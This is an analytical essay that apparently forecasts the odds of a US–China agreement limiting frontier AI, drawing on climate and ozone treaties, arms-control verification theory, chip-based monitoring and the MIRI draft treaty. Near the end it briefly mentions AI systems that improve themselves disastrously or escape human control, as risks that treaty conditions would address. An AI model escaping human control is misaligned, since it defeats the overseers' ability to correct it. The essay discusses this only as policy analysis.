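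A gap that large is hard to explain by selection alone. CSIS notes that matching cannot capture a government's secret intentions, and that governments that want the bomb have strong reason to hide them. But Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty very probably held some countries back, even if the true effect is smaller than sixfold.

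This rebuts the claim that treaties merely record what states already intended. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about enforcement, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has had some enforcement. Inspectors can report a violator to the UN Security Council, and powerful countries have used sanctions and military force against suspected weapons programmes, mostly in weaker states. Neither the United States nor China could easily use such measures against the other.

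If governments avoid promises they expect to break, as the selection argument holds, they should sign agreements at a low rate, but those they do sign should have a good chance of surviving their first few years. A forecaster should therefore also ask how much a proposed limit would constrain AI developers. If the US and China capped training runs at a level that no company planned to reach before 2029, they could sign quickly and comply fully without changing what anyone builds, and the Metaculus question about limiting frontier AI would perhaps still resolve as a yes.

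## What do climate and ozone treaties add?

The United States and China have both joined two broad climate treaties, neither of which requires them to cut emissions by a set amount. Both have also accepted binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which were much cheaper to give up than fossil fuels. This record makes a broad, weak AI agreement look more likely than the arms control record does, but it barely changes the odds of a strict one.

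Climate is a useful comparison for AI because both involve valuable civilian industry. Governments own their missiles and can order the armed forces to scrap them, but private companies produce most greenhouse gases and build most advanced AI, so a government that accepts a limit must impose it on private firms. Each country can also benefit from others' restraint without holding back itself. One that keeps burning coal while others cut emissions still gets a cooler climate. The temptation may be even stronger with AI, because a country that keeps developing it while others pause gets a bigger lead as well as less risk.

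### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal talks | December 1986 to September 1987 | April 1995 to December 1997 | December 2011 to December 2015 |
| Took effect | January 1989 | February 2005 | November 2016 |
| Who had to meet limits | Every member, with extra time for poorer ones | Industrialised members only | Nobody: members must set targets but need not meet them |
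| Enforcement | Ban on trade in the chemicals with non-members | Penalty added to a country's next target | Public reporting and review |
| Result | Worldwide phase-out of the main chemicals by 2010 | Little effect on global emissions | Lower projected warming, but still well above the treaty's goal |

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments had been discussing the ozone layer since 1982 and had signed a framework convention in 1985, so the protocol was harder to reach than its nine months of talks suggest. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries backed the 1987 text, which every member of the United Nations later ratified.

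Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of this success to the treaty's design. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat of these restrictions was enough that members never had to impose them. Rich members also paid poorer members' costs of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991, a year after governments agreed to set up that fund.

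The problem was also unusually easy to solve. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths avoided, and that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. The US Senate approved the treaty 83–0.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only that CFC use fall by half. Members agreed on a full phase-out three years later, and they can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying the treaty again. Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

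The Kyoto Protocol lacked support in the US Senate from the start. In July 1997, five months before governments finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that bound the United States but set no limits for developing countries, including China. The final treaty had both features. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

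Canada ratified Kyoto but made little effort to comply. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, yet by 2005 they were about 25% above it. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could penalise it. The industrialised countries that stayed met their targets for 2008 to 2012 on paper, but some did so by buying surplus permits. Russia and other former communist countries had many to sell because their emissions had plunged when their industries collapsed around 1990.

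The Paris Agreement let every government choose its own target, which avoided the fight over who should cut emissions under Kyoto. Hours before governments adopted the text, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence about rich countries' cuts. A binding target would probably have required Senate approval. Without a binding target, President Obama could join by executive agreement, and the treaty took effect within 11 months of its adoption.

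Nearly every country has stayed in the Paris Agreement, but the United States has left twice. It was out from November 2020 to February 2021, and it left again on January 27, 2026, a year after the United Nations received its notice, Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026) reported. The only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. The United States is also due to leave the underlying 1992 climate convention in 2027, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports, even though the Senate approved that treaty.

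The United States left the Paris Agreement twice in about nine years of membership, a rate of 22% a year, compared with 2.9% for the arms treaties. One president made both decisions, so 22% is a poor estimate for American governments in general. But it suggests that the United States is more likely to leave an agreement that one party's presidents support and the other's oppose.

The Paris Agreement's effect on warming is hard to isolate. Projections before Paris had exceeded 4°C, according to a draft text from COP31, the November 2026 UN climate summit (described in CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*). The UN's October 2026 assessment projects warming by 2100 of about 2.6°C if governments do what they have promised and 2.8°C on the current path (covered in KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*). Both figures are above the Paris goal of well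 below 2°C. Solar panels and batteries have also become much cheaper since 2015, so the treaty accounts for only part of the improvement.

COP31 was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overall political agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. Governments still adopted 46 narrower decisions there, Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports.

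### The 2014 US–China announcement

The best climate evidence on the United States and China is the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, which Obama and Xi made in Beijing on November 12, 2014. The United States said it "intends" to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China said it "intends" to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The text has no penalties or verification.

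The talks took nine months and were almost entirely secret. The journalist Jeff Goodell, in *How a deal was sealed*, traces them to a phone call in February from Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, to his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. Chinese leaders were interested but not eager, so Obama wrote to Xi in March. In June the US government proposed new limits on power plant emissions, which helped its negotiators show they were serious. At talks in Beijing that summer, Chinese officials said a deal might have to wait until 2015.

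Xi then skipped a UN climate meeting in New York in September, but he sent a vice-premier, Zhang Gaoli, to tell Obama that he would do the deal. Some observers took Xi's absence as a bad sign. China put its numbers forward only in late October. The Americans wanted a peak before 2030, but China's top leadership had already approved 2030 as the date. The two sides settled the last details the day before the summit began.

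A forecaster following the news that September would probably have lowered the odds just as Xi was agreeing. A lack of public talks is therefore only weak evidence against a joint announcement on AI, but much stronger evidence against a treaty with inspections, which officials could hardly draft in secret in a few months.

The two presidents issued another climate statement in September 2015, on the same day as their promise on hacking, and both countries joined the Paris Agreement a year later. But Mitch McConnell, about to become Senate majority leader, had called the 2014 deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). The political scientist David Victor told Goodell it was not yet clear whether the deal was an American agreement or only Obama's.

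It turned out to be closer to Obama's. The Supreme Court blocked the power plant rules in 2016, and the Trump administration abandoned the target. The research firm Rhodium Group's preliminary estimate is that American emissions in 2025 were 18% below their 2005 level, well short of the promised 26–28%.

China has done better. Its non-fossil share was already 21.7% in 2025, according to figures in S&P Global's *China targets 50% non-fossil power generation by 2030 in 15th Five-Year plan* (2026). Myllyvirta's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* (2026) found that its carbon dioxide emissions were flat or falling from March 2024 to the end of 2025. They fell a further 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026, though Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026) attributes that drop to disrupted oil supplies. China's emissions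 may well have peaked about six years early.

This shows that China can keep a promise to the United States about its own industry, but not that the promise changed what China did. Goodell reports that China had already set the 20% goal internally. The White House fact sheet on the deal, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, says the United States expected China's emissions to peak before 2030 anyway.

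A similar announcement on AI would not need a treaty. Trump and Xi could each say that their country "intends" to keep training runs below some size, and those limits could be just as undemanding.

### Why a treaty is rarely broad, deep and well enforced

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract most countries, get them to comply, and require deep cuts, all at the same time. Achieving one or two of these is easy, but improving one usually makes another worse. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, so keeping them in the treaty meant requiring less of them.

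A simple game shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose ten identical countries each decide how many units of emissions to cut. Each unit cut is worth $1 to every country, no matter which one cuts it. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 dollars, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than the $1 per unit it gets back. If all ten do this, each receives $10 in benefits and pays $0.50, for a net gain of $9.50. They would do best together by cutting ten units each, in which case each would receive $100 and pay $50, for a net gain of $50. But a country that goes back to one unit while the other nine continue receives $91 and pays only $0.50.

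| Cut by each of ten members | Net gain from staying | Net gain from quitting | Penalty needed to stop a country quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | $18.00 | $18.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 units | $37.50 | $45.50 | $8.00 |
| 10 units | $50.00 | $90.50 | $40.50 |

The penalty needed is (*q* − 1)²/2, so it rises much faster than the cuts. A penalty of 50 cents is enough to keep all ten countries in a shallow treaty, and embarrassment might be a large enough penalty. The deepest treaty needs a penalty 81 times as large.

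The other nine countries could threaten to abandon the treaty if the tenth quits, but doing so would reduce their net gain from $41 to $9.50, so the tenth has little reason to believe them.

A small treaty can hold together without outside penalties. Suppose three countries form a treaty and each cuts three units, the amount that is best for the group. Each member's net gain is $11.50. If one quits, the other two will cut only two units each, and the quitter still gets $11.50, so it gains nothing by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the same mechanism, in which members reward a country for joining by doing more themselves and punish it for leaving by doing less. With four members, though, each gets $14 from staying and $15.50 from quitting, so one leaves. The three-country treaty raises total cuts from 10 units to only 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation.

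Barrett reached a similar result in 1994. Agreements are "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", as VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises it. Montreal avoided this trade-off because its trade ban was a large penalty, and members were willing to impose it because it also protected their own manufacturers. Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could negotiate a looser target for that period or miss the target again.

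The Paris Agreement relies on review instead of penalties. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this approach in an experiment described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players set a common goal, made pledges and put chips into a pot to avert a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how many chips it would take. When players reviewed each other's pledges, goals and pledges rose but contributions did not, according to slides by Barrett.

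The trade-off is milder for a deal between two countries. In a two-country version of the game, the countries do best jointly if each cuts two units, which gives each a net gain of $2 rather than $1.50. A country that cheats gets $2.50 until the other notices. The other then does best by also going back to one unit, so its threat to retaliate is believable. Barrett makes the same point about trade, where bilateral agreements are easy to enforce because each side can retaliate against the other alone.

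### Which treaty does AI resemble?

The case for Montreal as a precedent is that a few companies dominate the industry. Barrett thought aluminium was a good candidate for its own treaty because ten companies made more than half the world's supply, and advanced AI is at least as concentrated. Developers also depend on chips that few companies can make, so members of an AI treaty could deny chips to non-members, much as Montreal's members threatened to stop trading CFCs with non-members. The 2023 Metaculus workshop's treaty scenario relied on that kind of pressure.

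But nobody has a cheap substitute for a more capable AI model, so a company that stops at a training cap gives up the product its customers want most. CFC makers, by contrast, could sell a replacement to the same customers. Threatening to cut off chip supplies works best against countries that can't make their own chips, and China is trying to become self-sufficient. The threat would therefore be more useful for bringing third countries into a US–China agreement than for getting China to sign one.

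Barrett points out that if crossing a known threshold meant certain catastrophe for every country, each would hold back out of self-interest, without enforcement. If AI has such a threshold, it could be easier to address than either ozone or climate. Some people think a superintelligent system would be one, but governments would have to agree that the threshold exists and roughly where it is, and so far they have not.

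Kyoto is the closest match for a binding cap on AI training. A cap would impose costs on a few leading countries while development could move elsewhere, a problem Barrett calls *leakage* for emissions. The Senate would probably ask, as it did in 1997, whether China had accepted equal limits. An AI treaty would start in a better position than Kyoto on that point, because nobody is proposing to leave China out. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of negotiating among nearly 200 countries, because only a few would have to agree at first.

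The two governments' parallel statements on AI in September 2026 look most like Paris and the 2014 announcement. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a former Obama administration adviser, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that self-chosen targets were an important principle in the US–China climate talks even before 2014. The same approach to AI would let each government publish its own limits and report on them.

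Paris is therefore the better guide to what the United States and China might sign soon, and Kyoto to what would happen if they attempted a strict cap. Montreal becomes a good precedent only if limits require little sacrifice, for instance because developers find a safer way to build equally useful systems.

### What this does to the odds

The United States and China both joined two broad climate treaties between 1988 and 2025, the 1992 convention and the Paris Agreement. The count starts in 1988 because an international conference in Toronto proposed the first global emissions target that year. Adding their 2014 joint climate announcement makes three broad or weak agreements in 38 years, or 7.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in three years is 22%. This figure is shaky because the 2014 announcement was partly preparation for Paris.

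The US and China never both accepted a binding limit on carbon dioxide in those 38 years. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/40 chance, or 2.5%, of such a limit each year and 7% over three years. The annual chance is barely higher than the 2.0% for a binding US–China limit on arms.

Ozone treaties give a higher annual rate for strict limits. The United States and China have both accepted the Montreal Protocol and its 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs. Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work on this, and the US Senate approved the amendment 69–27 in 2022, with support from American companies that made the alternatives. Two such limits in the 47 years since 1979 is 4.3% a year, still within the arms control range of 2.0% to 4.5%. Including the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury would raise the rate to 6.4%,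 but industry had workable substitutes for most of what these three treaties restricted.

Cooperation also depends on who is president. The US and Chinese governments issued joint climate statements in at least six of the 13 years from 2013 to 2025, all under Obama or Biden and none under Trump. Even under Biden, China suspended climate talks in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Trump has been more willing to deal with Xi on AI than on climate, so the gap between presidents may be smaller for AI. A forecaster who began with arms control should raise the odds that the two governments adopt parallel AI limits, each choosing its own, before 2029, perhaps towards 20%, but keep the odds of a binding and verified cap below 10%.

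## Why is arms control between rivals rare, and is AI a harder case?

Rivals rarely limit their weapons, partly because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. This problem is worse for AI because armies and businesses use much the same technology, so inspectors would have to look closely at systems full of unrelated secrets. Better algorithms also steadily weaken any limit on computing power. But AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can count.

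### Why a government might refuse inspectors

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, according to Coe and Vaynman. They think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't save money by agreeing to limits, is incomplete, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They try to explain why a government would refuse inspections.

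Their model has two states: a builder that could secretly develop a new weapon, and a monitor that wants to prevent this and could respond with an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Both would save money if the builder promised not to develop the weapon in return for better terms on whatever they disagree about.

In each period, a secret attempt to build the weapon costs the builder *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success reveals itself, and the monitor detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the largest reward for compliance that the monitor can afford to offer, and *G* the builder's gain from having the weapon rather than facing punishment without it. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the builder complies if

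[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance of exposure times the reward the builder would lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and λ is 5%. The monitor then has to detect at least 37% of unsuccessful attempts. If the builder can work twice as fast, so that λ is 10%, the minimum rises to 89%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

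Satellites and spies may provide enough detection. If they don't, the builder has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. The builder will not allow so much access that the monitor would gain more from exploiting that knowledge than from keeping the deal. This limit is the *security requirement*. Suppose it lets the monitor detect at most 50% of attempts. If the builder is slow, a deal needs only 37% detection, so the two states can settle anywhere between 37% and 50%. If the builder is fast, a deal needs 89%, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

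In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the builder was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitor would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. This is why much of the technical work on AI verification aims at checks that reveal only compliance.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

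After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, planning to revive them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. He had good reason to fear this, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

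Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft were harder to track, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted that any limit on land or air forces include inspections. Britain refused, partly because its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were.

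Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar limits in SALT I in 1972, after satellites had improved. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections of any site at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

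These cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off is one cause of failure, but they don't show how often it is the decisive one. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and give no success rate for negotiations. Their best-known figure is that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but a forecaster can't turn a share of military spending into a probability of agreement.

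The trade-off also doesn't explain why governments want a deal. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war and contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, a workable inspection system may go unused until both governments see some such advantage in a deal.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Almost every military technology is *dual-use*, meaning it also has civilian applications. Governments have limited many such technologies, so being dual-use doesn't rule out an agreement by itself. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two features that matter. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors will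 come across more unrelated secrets when a technology is highly integrated.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few technical obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements avoid or restrict inspections |
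| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements need close inspection, which states can often accept | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements |

They call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Its only arms control agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

A technology can move into the dead zone over time, as space technology did. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from possible orbital weapons, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. Three rounds of talks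 between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it had a military purpose, and that could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. AI is not one of the 24 technologies, and they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, which describes much of military AI. They extrapolate the prediction from five cases, but it is still a reasonable warning about any treaty that would require inspectors to sort military software from civilian software.

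They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities. The presidents' understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, as American officials describe it, is one such limit. But a government may not learn of a rival's violation until the damage is done.

### Counting chips instead of reading code

A limit on training can avoid some of these problems by targeting hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Governments could search for older chips using sales records, electricity use,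 informants and spies.

This makes a training limit look more like a limit on nuclear material. Outsiders can find the facility, but inspectors have to go inside to learn what it is being used for. But a nuclear plant is usually isolated from the rest of the economy, whereas a data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. Governments will probably accept close inspection only if it can protect those secrets.

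Baker thinks that good preparation could reduce these difficulties to a level that governments managed with nuclear weapons. There is precedent for disclosing the sites of data centres. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. But this depends on developing chip checks that are secure, affordable and private. Baker also warned in 2023 that governments would probably be willing to spend less on inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority.

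In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose one such check. Each AI chip would come with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. If the United States and China didn't trust each other's processors, each could supply one, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

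Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That might deter large-scale tampering, but it wouldn't reliably catch a government that needed only a few altered chips to steal a powerful model.

Nobody has yet run such a system between rivals. That is a fair reason for scepticism, but Baker's history partly offsets it by showing that nuclear verification also started out weak. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the system has had more than 50 years to develop. The immaturity of AI verification is therefore weak evidence that it can't work, but stronger evidence against a strict treaty in the next few years, because trusted hardware takes time to design, test and install.

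### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A fixed limit on training computation becomes less restrictive over time, whereas a limit of 1,000 missiles means roughly the same thing ten years later. As developers improve their algorithms and data, they need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

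At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ about 4.2 years from now. If the number fell sixfold each year, the same drop would take about 2.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. The MIRI draft would at first require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If that limit had to fall by two-thirds each year, it would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually it could cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

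They would therefore restrict research on better AI methods too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so investigators could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

That is much weaker than counting chips. A few researchers can work out an idea without building anything that a satellite could see. The plan also assumes that people do the research, and a list of scientists to interview becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of that work. Algorithmic progress is the hardest objection to a computing cap to answer. A cap may still be valuable because it slows progress, but it needs frequent revision as algorithms improve, and each revision reopens the negotiation.

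### When would cheating pay?

Catching cheats is only useful if the prospect of getting caught deters them. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to find out when it would. In it, two countries have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race to build more powerful AI.

Let *W* be the value of winning that race, *p* the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both, and *w* the chance that the country that cheated first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is then worth *W*(1 − *p*)*w*, and a country gains by cheating only if this is more than 1.

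In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If the cheater's chance of winning is *w*, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, or 1.35*w*, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is more than 74%.

The faster cheating is detected, the smaller the cheater's head start. If the other country notices at once, two evenly matched rivals each have about a 50% chance of winning, and cheating is worth only 0.68. If the cheating stays hidden long enough to raise the cheater's chance to 80%, it is worth 1.08 and becomes tempting.

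The next table applies the same formula to other assumptions. It gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays.

| Value of winning | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

All the figures in the bottom row are below 50%. If winning is worth three times as much as keeping the agreement, cheating pays even if the other side detects it immediately, and better verification can't save the deal. At the other extreme, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating a bad bet even for a certain winner. That happens when *p* is above 1 − 1/*W*, or one third if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from their own inequality.)

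The encouraging 74% depends heavily on the value assigned to winning. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.5 because they assume governments care less about gains beyond what they already have. They say a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would set it between 2 and 10. Their assumption may hold for cautious governments, but a country that expects AI to bring lasting dominance could easily set the value higher than 1.5.

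The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A race without an agreement should be riskier than the average future, so 10% is defensible. But whether a government cheats depends on what its leaders believe, and they may disagree with the researchers. For leaders who see no risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile at a 67% chance of winning, even if winning is worth only 1.5.

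The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the threshold in their example drops from 74% to 68%, because a failed attempt to cheat is less damaging.

The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. With the paper's numbers, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and refuse to sign. Its rival could try to persuade it with concessions elsewhere, such as on trade. If the leading country thought the chance of catastrophe was 20%, it would value the race at 0.96 and sign without concessions.

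Chips that block forbidden uses are not necessarily safer than chips that only report them. If chips only report, both countries keep the computing power to start racing as soon as the deal collapses. A country that secretly gets around the block on its chips, however, can pull far ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted.

### Distrust, rivalry and disagreement about the danger

*AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collected expectations from several fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, just before Xi's September 2026 visit. Kevin Allison saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. Days later, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which was roughly what Allison had predicted.

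Distrust was one reason for pessimism. Elly Rostoum pointed out that the 2015 US–China understanding on hacking was "pretty much gone". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues more broadly that the United States often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process.

This is a real risk, but the INF Treaty is a counterexample, since the United States eventually left after accusing Russia of cheating. The hacking understanding had no inspectors, so it is a weak precedent for a verified treaty. Rivals negotiate verification because they distrust each other, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

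The wish to stay ahead is harder to overcome. Equal limits require the leading country to give up the most. James Lewis expected Xi to seek concessions that would give China an advantage over the United States, which makes American officials wary of any Chinese proposal. Rivalry doesn't always prevent agreement, though. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that governments have long used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to reduce danger, and that the Nixon administration pursued both aims with the ABM Treaty. An American president might therefore support a cap that preserved the American lead. China would have the same reason to reject that cap as it has to reject equal limits on warheads.

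The two governments also disagree about what the danger is. Allison argued that Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party, while Trump said in September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the risks of AI. If leaders don't think a race is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe can't deter them from starting one.

Emily Otto, another fellow, replied that both countries would want to stop an AI system that was improving itself and following its instructions in a disastrous way. She proposed that the United States lead by example and ban its companies from fully automating their AI research. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting. Both governments have since said they need to discuss AI risks.

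That makes the disagreement seem less absolute. But shared concern about accidents supports a hotline more than a cap, because each government can want to know when the other has lost control of a system and still want to build the most powerful system itself.

### What a strict agreement would demand

The MIRI draft shows how far an agreement would have to go if its purpose were to stop superintelligence altogether. Scher and colleagues would require governments to:

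- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor any above 10²²
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations
- find existing AI chips, and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility
- restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify
- put pressure on countries that refuse to take part, starting with export controls and sanctions.

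The ban would cover models well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train a new one with that much compute.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach the approval threshold of 10²². Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore easily break the approval rule but would find it much harder to break the ban.

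The United States and China would be the first members of a governing council, and each would have a veto. The head of a technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The two countries would also have to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

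Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, companies and investors would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and computing. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. A government that considers the risk much smaller, or expects to manage it as AI develops, has little reason to accept the plan.

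Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because chips will be harder to find once they have spread more widely. These are reasonable arguments for acting early, but governments have usually accepted their strongest inspection systems only after trying weaker ones. Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will doesn't exist yet, so they also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

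### How the limits would end

The MIRI draft could last for decades, until researchers had a strong record of making advanced AI safe. Governments are more likely to sign if they know how they can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared the exit terms of earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified what would count as achieving the treaty's purpose. The exit terms mostly dealt with what happens when a member wants to leave early.

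Finke recommends an initial five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

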